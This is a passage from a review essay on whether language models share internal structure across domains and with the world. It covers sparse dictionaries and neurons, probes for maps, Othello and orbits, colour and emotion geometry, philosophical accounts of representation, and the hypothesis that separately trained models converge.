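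| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Seven programming languages | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.449 | 0.417 | 0.464 |
| Chinese terms to English terms | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.533 | 0.754 |

The gain from Lean to HOL Light is clear, and both controls support it. A random dictionary with the same weighting does much worse, so the learned directions matter. Without the weighting, the learned dictionary does worse than the raw vectors, so what the two versions of a theorem share must be mostly in the rarer entries.

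The dictionary's largest improvement over the raw vectors was 45 points, for Metamath, but it beat simple text matching there by less than five. Text matching scored 0.615 because different formal languages use many of the same symbols and numbers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the dictionary reached 0.787 on Metamath. For programming languages, the dictionary did no better than text matching, which is hard to beat because translated programs tend to keep the same variable names. This result therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a common representation of programs.

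It isn't clear how much of the shared content is mathematical structure. Two versions of a theorem could match because both activate an entry for an unusual number or for a topic such as divisibility. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the training data for the model and the dictionary may have included the test statements. In the Chinese task, a much simpler method scored 0.760, slightly better than the dictionary. It removed the average of the raw vectors and the direction along which they varied most. The same method didn't help with HOL Light.

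This method lets researchers see which entries produced a match. When it matched the class "trainstation" in one database to "RailwayStation" in another, two entries for railroads and stations accounted for 93% of the similarity score. Researchers can then check whether a match depends on a plausible concept. Yang and colleagues only read the representations, so their results don't show whether the model uses those entries when it reasons about stations or proves theorems.

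### Numbers over time

Time series, such as hourly temperatures or daily sales, are further from ordinary prose than formal proofs are. Roger and colleagues converted each value in a series into one of 1,024 tokens and trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast the series. A copy with random starting weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps as a copy already trained on language to reach the same error. After 4,096 steps their errors were about the same size, so learning language first sped up training but didn't improve the final result much.

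To see what the forecasting model had reused, the researchers trained a crosscoder for each layer on both the original model reading the series as decimal numbers and the forecasting model reading them as the new tokens. They then ran Wikipedia text through the original model and the same encoder, and looked for entries active on both time series and prose.

They describe four of these entries. The first responds to series that jump to a new level and to passages full of measurements. The second responds to volatile series and to accounts of tropical cyclones. The third responds to isolated spikes and to minute-by-minute accounts of naval battles, and the fourth to missing data and to text with missing words or incomplete lists.

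These examples are suggestive but weak evidence. The researchers chose the four clearest cases from dictionaries totaling 114,688 entries, and they don't report how often equally convincing examples would appear by chance. The crosscoder also wasn't trained on prose. Its encoder keeps up to 64 entries for each vector, so it has to describe a passage about a hurricane with entries it learned from time series. Some entry will respond most strongly to hurricanes, whether or not the model's representations of storms and volatile series have anything in common. Brinkmann and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when they described Turkish sentences with a dictionary trained mostly on English.

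In another experiment, Roger and colleagues fitted a single weighted sum that turned the model's internal states, as it read prose, into a curve resembling some real time series. Across 1,920 passages, the curves matched 686 different series. In the controls, the number fell to 54 with random weights in the language model and to 4 with random tokens in place of prose. The trained model's states therefore vary over a text in more series-like ways than an untrained model's do. The resemblance was modest, however. For new passages, the average error corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64 between each curve and its best match among 10,000 series. The controls also test only the weighted sum, so they don't make the four crosscoder entries any more convincing.

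The researchers also removed parts of the network. In a version where they had retrained only the input and output layers, removing one attention head and one feed-forward block in an early layer increased the error by 15.5 on repeating series and 2.4 on other series. Removing these two components and three others from the original model did the most damage to prose with repetitive structure, such as lists of awards. But it also added 4.53 nats per token to the average loss, equivalent to choosing among about 90 times as many equally likely tokens. The model could then barely predict any text, so the greater damage to repetitive passages is only a hint that one mechanism handles repetition in both series and text. Roger and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

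### Code

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped the 16,000 entries of a dictionary for Gemma-2-2b by how often they were active in the same stretches of text. When they divided the entries into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other mainly on English prose. The entries' directions, which were not used in the grouping, also clustered by group. This agreement was far stronger than with shuffled labels or random directions.

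Code and mathematics may therefore share more with each other than with prose. The statistical significance (up to 954 standard deviations) mostly reflects the large number of entries, which would make even a weak tendency significant. Clusters also don't rule out sharing between groups, as with the medical and legal texts that Del compared.

The same researchers looked for parallelograms like the king–queen one among the dictionary entries and found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's own word vectors at an early layer, and found that these varied most along a direction corresponding mainly to word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which distorts the parallelogram linking the countries to their capitals. Removing such directions made the parallelograms much clearer, although the removal method used labelled pairs of words.

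In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared how two code models represent Python and Rust. The study used sets of neurons instead of a learned dictionary, so its results don't depend on a second round of training. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote prompts that contained it but varied everything else, kept the neurons that were active on all of them, and removed any that were also active when the word "for" appeared only in a comment, a string or a variable name. The remaining neurons should respond to the loop and not just to the word.

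The two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, largely agreed on which constructs had many such neurons, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. In both models, these neurons made up two to three times as large a share of the neurons active on a construct in Rust as in Python. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes its keywords less ambiguous. In both languages, loop-like and other construct-specific signals were clearest in layers 17 to 19 of Qwen and layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek.

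Wilam also measured sharing between Python and Rust for seven pairs of equivalent constructs. In DeepSeek, the overlap was 53% of the smaller set for loops and 15% for function definitions. In Qwen, it was 34% and 4%. Wilam counted any overlap above 10% as sharing, so all seven pairs passed in DeepSeek and six in Qwen.

That threshold is probably too low. In one layer of Qwen, randomly chosen Rust constructs shared an average of 11.2% of their combined neurons, or about 20% of each set if the sets are the same size. The comparison is rough because it covers only one layer and one language, but four of the seven Python–Rust pairs in Qwen fall below that level, so their overlap may be no greater than that of unrelated constructs. The overlap for loops and branching is more convincing.

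Wilam tested the neurons' effect only on Python in Qwen. Switching off the neurons for "import", "try", "while" and "assert" had a clearer effect on those constructs than switching off the same number of random neurons. The result was marginal for "for" and function definitions, and for "break" switching off random neurons had a larger effect. Even for "import", which had the largest effect, the probability of the right token fell by only about 5% relative to prompts where the word wasn't used as a Python keyword. Since the experiment didn't include Rust, neurons active in both languages may do different jobs in each.

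### One very large direction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a problem that affects many dictionaries. In some language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions, often almost regardless of the text. These massive activations help the model control its attention, but they can be so large that up to 99.9% of the variation in the model's vectors lies along a single line.

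A dictionary can reconstruct this line in many ways. Take a vector (12, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant one. One entry with direction (1, 0) and strength 12 reproduces it. Two entries with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 10, also reproduce it because their second coordinates cancel. TopK allows either solution as long as it stays within the limit on active entries. A penalty on the sum of strengths favours the single entry, because its sum is 12 instead of 20.

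The pair also looks more important than it is. Deleting one of the two entries leaves (6, −8), where one coordinate should be zero, and may make the model's predictions much worse. Ranking entries by the damage their removal causes would therefore put both near the top, even though they are an accident of how the dictionary was trained.

Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries on each of ten models, changing only the random seed. They counted an entry as recurring if another dictionary contained an entry with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important entries typically did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. In crosscoders trained on Pythia-1.4B, also, only 3–4% of the top 50 entries recurred.

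This matters for claims about shared structure because massive activations depend little on the subject of the text. An entry that helps to reconstruct them could be active on contracts, Rust programs and text about hurricanes, and seem important in all three, without representing anything the three have in common.

The usual measure of quality can miss the problem, since Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside the dominant line unexplained. Removing that line before training and adding it back afterwards raised the proportion of top entries that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models, and to 83–93% in the crosscoders. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on the sum of strengths to the TopK objective raised the proportion from 6.4% to 94.9%. Two Gemma models showed little of the problem even without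 these changes.

Removing the line improved the top of the ranking but not the dictionary as a whole. Between 44% and 68% of all entries recurred across runs, so many still depended on the seed. Paulo and Belrose had earlier found that only 30% recurred in dictionaries for Llama-3-8B. According to Delisle and Tan, later work by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that groups of entries tend to span the same subspaces in different runs even when the individual entries don't match. A claim that a model represents proofs in two languages within the same subspace may therefore be safer than a claim about a single entry. A minimum check on a promising cross-domain entry is to retrain the dictionary with another seed and see whether the entry reappears.

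A recurring entry may still reflect nothing that the language model learned. An untrained network already gives each token its own vector, so a dictionary trained on that network could contain an entry for "three" that is active on recipes, statutes and programs. The entry would be easy to name, but it would come from the tokens themselves. Training a second dictionary on the same network with random weights would show which apparently shared entries appear without any learning. Yang and colleagues used a different control, a random dictionary that replaced the learned directions but kept the trained language model.

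### Back to neurons

Dictionaries became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things. Several groups now doubt that this justifies avoiding neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the company Goodfire, reached a similar conclusion and describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. Neurons are part of the language model, so they don't depend on the seed or penalty researchers choose when training a dictionary.

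*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. A neuron that responds to many different texts may therefore still make one simple contribution each time.

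One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds "John" when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John".

Although computer security and religion have only a name in common here, this neuron meets the definition of sharing used so far. It does the same job in both subjects, and the model's answer depends partly on it. Copying its activity from one prompt to the other might even preserve the right answer. Layer 28 is near the end of this 32-layer model, where much of the computation goes into choosing the next word, so shared neurons at that depth may often reflect shared vocabulary.

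By contrast, the shared part of the adder that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama can't simply be a word, because the same total leads to a number in one task and a month in another. A similar test for the "John" neuron could use German, where the Gospel's author is "Johannes" but the password tool is still "John the Ripper". If the neuron contributes only the English name, it should help the model name the tool in a German prompt but do little to help it name the Gospel's author.

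## Probing for the structure of the real world

A neuron that produces the name "John" in both computer security and religion is shared between subjects, but the link between them is an accident of English. To test whether a model's structure also matches the world, researchers have to compare it with something they can establish independently of the model, such as a map, a calendar, the rules of a game or the law of gravity.

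### Maps, dates and a game board

In the best-known comparison with a map, Gurnee and Tegmark ran place names through Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' vectors. The probes also worked on places left out of their training. Other probes predicted dates, such as the year a historical figure died. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly.

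Li, Hopkins and colleagues studied the game of Othello, a world small enough to know completely. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board, and it learned to predict legal moves. They could read the state of the board from the transformer's vectors with nonlinear probes, but linear probes for black, white and empty squares did much worse.

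Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes work well when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. If a direction reads +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, then a black disc reads +1 before black's moves and −1 before white's. A linear probe for black discs must fit both cases, so the readings cancel out, even though the model represents the square perfectly.

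The Othello studies also tested whether the model uses its representation of the board. Editing that representation changes the moves the model predicts, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The place and date probes only read information from the models' vectors, so they don't show whether the models use it.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Probe scores for places are usually R², the proportion of the variation that the probe predicts. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a score means little until we know how well a much simpler method would do. For example, Polish place names tend to look Polish, so someone who had never seen a map could still guess roughly where many of the places are.

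Garg therefore places each score between two reference points. Let T be the quantity that the probe predicts, O a simple description of the input, and I the whole input. The floor is the best score anyone could get from O, and the ceiling is the best score anyone could get from I:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Here Var(T | O) is the uncertainty about T that remains once O is known, and E averages it over inputs. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

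(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

With a floor of 0.61 and a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.91 recovers 77% of the headroom (0.30/0.39). The floor and ceiling meet, leaving no headroom, if the answer can already be worked out from the simple description or can't be worked out even from the whole input.

An experiment with small transformers shows why a probe's score should be compared with both its floor and its ceiling. Garg trained the transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires estimating how much the true effects differ from study to study. A probe for the total weight of the evidence scored 0.64 on the original kind of data and 0.40 on a new kind, because the new data contained less information about the answer. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered 82% of the range between them, up from 78%.

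Garg then re-examined the published probes. For places, the simple description counted the two-, three- and four-letter sequences in each name. These counts alone gave a floor of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes still recovered between 63% and 77% of the headroom in these two sets, so the models contribute a good deal beyond spelling.

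For New York City, however, the floor was 0.33 (margin of error 0.29 to 0.37), and the published scores were 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 for the largest. Names of locations in the city often include a borough or a number, and these alone could account for the scores. The probes therefore provide no evidence that the models have a map of the city.

Letters are a rather weak baseline for the world map, however. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that, in fixed word vectors, many individual words have a similarity to place names that tracks latitude or longitude, with correlations up to 0.45, although none of these words gives a coordinate. This fits the finding by Karkada and colleagues that word counts alone can produce a map. A baseline using word vectors would probably score higher than 0.61, so less of the result could be credited to the language model.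 The right baseline depends on the question. Whether the geography came from word counts matters a great deal if we want to know whether the network works out anything beyond those counts, but not if we only want to know whether the model contains accurate geography.

For Othello, the simple description recorded which player had placed each disc but ignored all flips. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the list of moves determines the board.

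| Probe | Floor | Accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.80 | About 0.89 | 45% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

An accuracy of 0.74 is lower than a baseline that ignores the flips would achieve, though it is above the 0.46 expected by chance. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes nearly all of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, which is good evidence that the model keeps track of flips. This result and the edits that changed the model's moves make the Othello board the clearest case of a network trained only on sequences that represents the state of the world behind them. It is also an unusually easy case, since the model was trained on millions of games and every game contained all the information needed to reconstruct the board.

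The same method supports some claims about truth and undermines others. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements such as "fifty-one is larger than forty-two". Short sequences of letters and words predict the truth of these statements with 97–99% accuracy, so a probe's success on them is almost no evidence that the model represents truth. But probes trained on number comparisons also scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where wording learned from the comparisons did no better than chance, with a floor of 0.49. The probes closed 94% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, probes scored 0.96–0.99 on negated translations, against a floor of 0.50. Shared wording can't explain this transfer, which strengthens the case for a truth direction that works in several subjects.

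Chen, Wu and colleagues reported that probes can predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status with 94–98% accuracy. A classifier given only the text of the conversations reached 92–98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether the model represents them.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Even a probe far above its floor may find a description of the world that falls short of the law behind it. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. This gave excellent predictions of their positions but didn't explain the shape. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between any two masses,

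F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also covers tides and falling apples. For a claim about structure shared across domains, this difference is important, because an ellipse describes orbits while a force can be reused in other problems.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits, as Kepler's laws do, has also learned the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They simulated ten million solar systems, wrote the positions of the planets and their sun as sequences of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems it had not seen.

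The researchers then looked at how the model learned new tasks. Newtonian mechanics describes orbits using the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers made 100 small data sets, each based on a simple function of these quantities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. If the original model represented orbits using these quantities, the copies should have treated orbits with similar values alike. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for very similar ones.

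In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues gave the model the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to see what law its predictions followed. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none was Newton's law. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

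The odd formulas show that the network's errors were not small deviations from Newton's law. They aren't necessarily laws the network had learned, because a search for a formula has to return one even when the predictions follow no simple rule.

A problem of the kind Garg describes also arises here. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so positions alone can't be used to work out the strength of the force, and the ceiling must be below 1. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the planet's mass no longer mattered, and for the simulated systems, they supplied two true force values from every test orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. Symbolic regression again returned a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), so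 missing information about mass probably isn't the whole explanation.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to Othello, and their results seem to conflict with those from the probes. They fine-tuned models on small data sets that gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. They then checked whether different sequences of moves that lead to the same board received the same label, and whether different boards received different labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first check and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had given the model no advantage on this test.

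One explanation is that the models group boards by which moves are legal next. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. A lossy compressor would do the same, since the correct prediction is the same for all boards with the same legal moves. This result is compatible with the 0.99 accuracy of the probe for "mine" and "theirs", because a network can represent the board in a readable form and still rely on something coarser when it learns an unrelated task from 100 examples. But readable structure is less useful than it seems if the model doesn't use it to learn new tasks. Among the models that Vafa and colleagues tested, those that scored better on the labelling test were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which player has more discs.

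### From Kepler to Newton by forgetting

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to the way Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector with random starting values. The vectors for neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than those for distant bins, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close. It learned this only partly. A linear probe on the trained vectors predicted the true coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents distance this inaccurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on the square of the distance.

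Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. Small errors built up over successive steps until simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away, so the researchers added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to correct them. With both changes, a transformer predicted orbits better than one that used bins. Yet with a context of 100 positions, its method was still closer to Kepler's, which fits an ellipse to the orbit, than to Newton's, which computes the force. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9.

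The last change was to let the network see only the two most recent positions. Newton's law makes this enough for short steps, because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

where Δt is the time between positions and the acceleration follows from the force. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse easily, but a network that computes the force can work out the third. The scores duly reversed: about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

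This is a good reply to the view that the original result shows transformers can't represent forces, but a weaker one to Vafa and colleagues, because the new study read the force with probes and did not test whether the network would apply it to new tasks. In the simplified data every sun had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's current position, which the network received as input. The force might therefore be fairly easy to read even from an untrained network with the same architecture, and that network's score would be a useful baseline.

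The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions than the network that contained the force law, because an ellipse fitted to 100 noisy points is more reliable than a force calculated from two. The researchers obtained the network with the force law only by withholding information that would have helped it predict. This complicates the hope that training a network to predict will lead it to the deepest account of its data. Training favours whatever predicts best from the available context, and when a planet's orbit is already visible, that is the shape of the orbit.

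Liu and colleagues describe the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter and speculate that only a Newtonian one could handle radically new situations. That label seems a little harsh. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts Kepler's model with one that merely fits smooth curves to a planet's observed path across the sky, and credits Kepler with greater understanding because the observations follow from a compact arrangement of objects in space. Orbits are close to ellipses, so the Keplerian network has found structure in the world, though that structure is specific to one domain.

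### Colour, pitch, emotion and taste

Human perception, like physical law, is a kind of structure outside the text. People judge orange to be more like red than like green, and psychologists can turn many such judgments into a map. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) looked for matching maps in four language models trained only on text, each with three to eight billion weights.

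The researchers gave the models short prompts, such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A", and recorded the vector at the last token. For each layer, they calculated the distances between the vectors for different colours, drew a map that preserved them as well as possible, and compared it with one based on human judgments. They did the same for musical pitches and tastes. For emotions, they used published ratings of how pleasant, intense and controlled each emotion word is.

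At the layers that best matched human judgments, the colours formed a circle like the colour wheel, the pitches formed an arc from low to high, and the emotions were arranged largely by pleasantness and intensity. The map of tastes had roughly the right shape, but its individual distances matched human judgments less well. The match was usually weak in the first layers, strongest somewhere in the middle and weaker again towards the end, though the emotions kept their arrangement into later layers than the others did.

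The emotion result is the most interesting of these, because a word like "afraid" doesn't spell out how pleasant fear is. The colour and pitch prompts contain much more of the relevant information. The code #9B081A gives the amounts of red, green and blue (155, 8 and 26 out of 255), and the pitches were written as frequencies, such as 261.63 Hz. The model still has to interpret the code to arrange colours in a circle, but part of the geometry is in the prompt, just as the names of New York locations include borough names and numbers. Comparing the models' maps with maps calculated directly from the codes and frequencies would show how much the models add.

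In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) avoided this problem by using names that people had given to colours, such as "dark green", in up to ten languages. They compared the models' vectors with CIE–LAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored between 0 and 0.2. The score was highest in the first few layers and had dropped by about 80% by the last layer. Names that included a basic colour word, such as "bright red", had peak scores three to four times higher than names without one, such as "dull teal".

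The arrangement of colours in one language resembled that in another much more closely than it resembled human perception, with scores between languages of 0.56 to 0.71 in the lookup table at the start of the network and 0.29 to 0.56 at the end. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of how languages name colours, not of how colours look, and that languages partly share it. This is a useful warning for the wider claim, because languages can share an arrangement that matches perception poorly.

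The decline with depth may be an artifact. Loyola and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a name, so a few enormous values of the kind that Delisle and Tan describe could dominate the result. Earlier studies of whole sentences found that languages converge in the middle layers, whereas here they mostly become less similar. In Gemma-2-9B, agreement between languages fell from 0.62 to 0.13 in the middle of the network and then recovered to 0.47. This is easier to explain as interference from such values than as the model losing and regaining a shared geometry. Both scores were also lowest where most of the variation lay along a few directions, as the interference explanation predicts.

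A probe can recover facts about colour even when a model's representations match human perception poorly. In Mistral-7B, a linear probe distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy at layer 6, though a probe could probably do well on that task from words such as "red" and "blue" alone. Loyola and colleagues also report that probes do better at layers that match CIE–LAB more closely, with a correlation of 0.70 in one model. But only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant, and about 5% would be by chance.

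### What makes a state represent something

The disagreements over maps, boards and forces are partly about evidence and partly about what it means for an internal state to represent something. Philosophers answer the second question in three broad ways that are relevant to language models.

A structure usually matches many things. A circle of twelve evenly spaced points, for example, fits the months of the year and the hours on a clock face equally well. This is a problem for the view that a state represents whatever its structure matches. On that view, Llama-2's vectors for places represent the Earth's surface because distances between the vectors follow distances on the ground.

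Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever somebody sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever it correlates with, it must represent "dog or horse in poor light", and the person hasn't made a mistake about the horse, so correlation alone can't explain how a representation could be wrong. Similarly, a direction that correlates with latitude will also correlate with temperature and with how often people write about snow, and a high probe score doesn't determine which of these the model represents.

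Defenders of structural matching can answer that careful tests rule out rival interpretations. Quito lies almost on the equator but is high and cool, so a model that places it by latitude isn't just tracking temperature. Enough cases like this leave few candidates. Such tests work well against rival interpretations that researchers can think of and separate. They can't distinguish between two properties that always vary together in the data, and they don't explain why a model that put Quito in the Patagonian Andes would be wrong rather than merely different.

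The second answer is that a language model contains only a statistical summary of text and represents the world only in a figurative sense. Karkada's derivation of a map from word counts supports this view. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reply in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that this description misses a distinction people need. A doctor who receives an unexpected diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to trust it, but "the model matched statistical patterns" is equally true of a good diagnosis and an absurd one. The doctor could ask instead whether the patterns follow the way the disease causes its symptoms, but that is another way of asking whether the model understands.

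This argument shows that some statistical summaries are better than others for reasons that lie inside the model, though "understanding" may not be the best word for the difference. A sceptic could accept every distinction the doctor needs and describe it as one between robust and fragile mechanisms, but would then be giving up the claim that nothing inside the model corresponds to the disease.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a different sceptical argument, that even a very rich internal model of the world would have no meaning of its own. It holds that meaning comes from a practice in which people give reasons and hold one another to them, and that a world model is "a representation without a practice". That may be right about meaning, but people can learn from things that have no meaning of their own. Tree rings record dry years, although trees take no part in such a practice.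 Someone reading a model to learn about the world needs its states to be accurate and legible, which they can be even if the model means nothing by them.

The third answer is that a state represents something only if the system uses it. One version, developed by Ruth Millikan, ties content to function: a state represents dogs if it evolved to guide behaviour towards dogs, so it is in error when a horse triggers it in poor light. In a familiar objection, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact copy of a person. The copy would act just like the original, but on this view it would have no thoughts about anything because it has no history. Language models have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's response, that functions can also come from learning and from feedback on success and failure.

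Training gives a language model feedback on how well it predicts text. A critic can therefore argue that the latitude direction's function is to predict what people write about a place, whether or not it is true. On this view, the male–female direction that treats all cats as female would be performing its function perfectly. The best reply is to ask why a state improves predictions. The latitude direction's success depends on getting latitude right if it helps because places at similar latitudes have similar seasons, but not if it helps only because writers share a misconception. Settling this in each case requires knowing how later parts of the network use the direction.

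Queloz and Beckmann combine the structural and functional answers. They look for "sound circuitry", meaning mechanisms whose states match the relevant parts of a subject for reasons that aren't accidental, and which use that match to produce correct answers. Their main example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and prompted it for one more symptom to ask about. It proposed visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Inside the model, the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which the text had not mentioned, and these activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model proposed loss of appetite instead, which fits the rival diagnosis of a bile duct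 problem. Queloz and Beckmann's other example is the adder in Llama, which supports broader trust because the same mechanism handles many kinds of question.

The evidence also suggests that a model seldom has a single mechanism for a task. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it reaches "Austin" partly by identifying Texas and partly through a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In GPT-2, suppressing an attention head that copies a name can cause later heads to copy it instead. Because of backups like these, a component may matter even if ablating it has no effect on the output. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks a sound mechanism, because a cruder one may have overridden it, as with the month questions for which Llama computed the right total and then named the wrong month.

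This makes the functional view harder to refute than it should be, because someone could respond to the orbit experiments by proposing that the network does represent force somewhere but that other mechanisms overrode it. That proposal is worth taking seriously only if researchers can find the mechanism and show what it does when nothing interferes, as Feucht and colleagues did for Llama's adder. Queloz and Beckmann also hold that a sound mechanism justifies trust only if it is reliably active and controls the output. A correct representation of force that never affected the network's answers would give no reason to believe its next prediction, even if a person who found the representation could learn physics from it.

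## Comparing separately trained models

Vafa and colleagues could test their network against Newton's law because physicists already knew the law. For most of what a language model represents, nobody has a known answer to check against, so some researchers look at whether separately trained models agree. They argue that if networks with different designs and training data arrive at the same arrangement of things, the most likely reason is that the world itself has that arrangement.

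Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known version of this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They suggest that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they have different training objectives and when some learn from text and others from pictures. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, text and pictures are the shadows, and networks trained on either gradually learn to represent the reality that produces them.

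Two models can have matching representations even if neither shares representations across domains. Both could store chain reactions twice, once for bombs and once for compost, and place the copies the same way. Conversely, each could have a single representation of chain reactions but place it so differently that no simple map connects the two models. A match between models would be stronger evidence of sharing if the matching parts were separable features that each model uses in many subjects, or if a model trained only on nuclear physics could use the internal states of one trained only on gardening. There is some evidence that separable features match across models, but apparently nobody has tried the physics and gardening experiment.

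### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards convergence. A representation that has to work for many tasks must satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations qualify. A larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best of them. Deep networks also tend to prefer simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to grow with size. This last argument has the same weakness as the description-length argument, since Howe and Wingate's networks missed a simpler solution.

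They also prove convergence for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of events that produce pictures and descriptions. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The best such network gives observations a and b a dot product equal, apart from a constant, to

log(P(a, b) / P(a)P(b)).

Karkada and colleagues used the same quantity to derive the circle of months. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either, then pictures occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. A network trained on the pictures and one trained on the descriptions must therefore end up with the same table of dot products.

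Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues, who acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover such cases. Even in the ideal world that the proof assumes, the networks converge on a table of which things occur together, which would link thunder with lightning without recording which causes the other.

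### Two ways to measure agreement

To compare two separately trained models, researchers run the same items through both and compare how the items relate to one another in each. They can't compare the models' vectors number by number, because the seventh coordinate in one model doesn't correspond to the seventh in the other.

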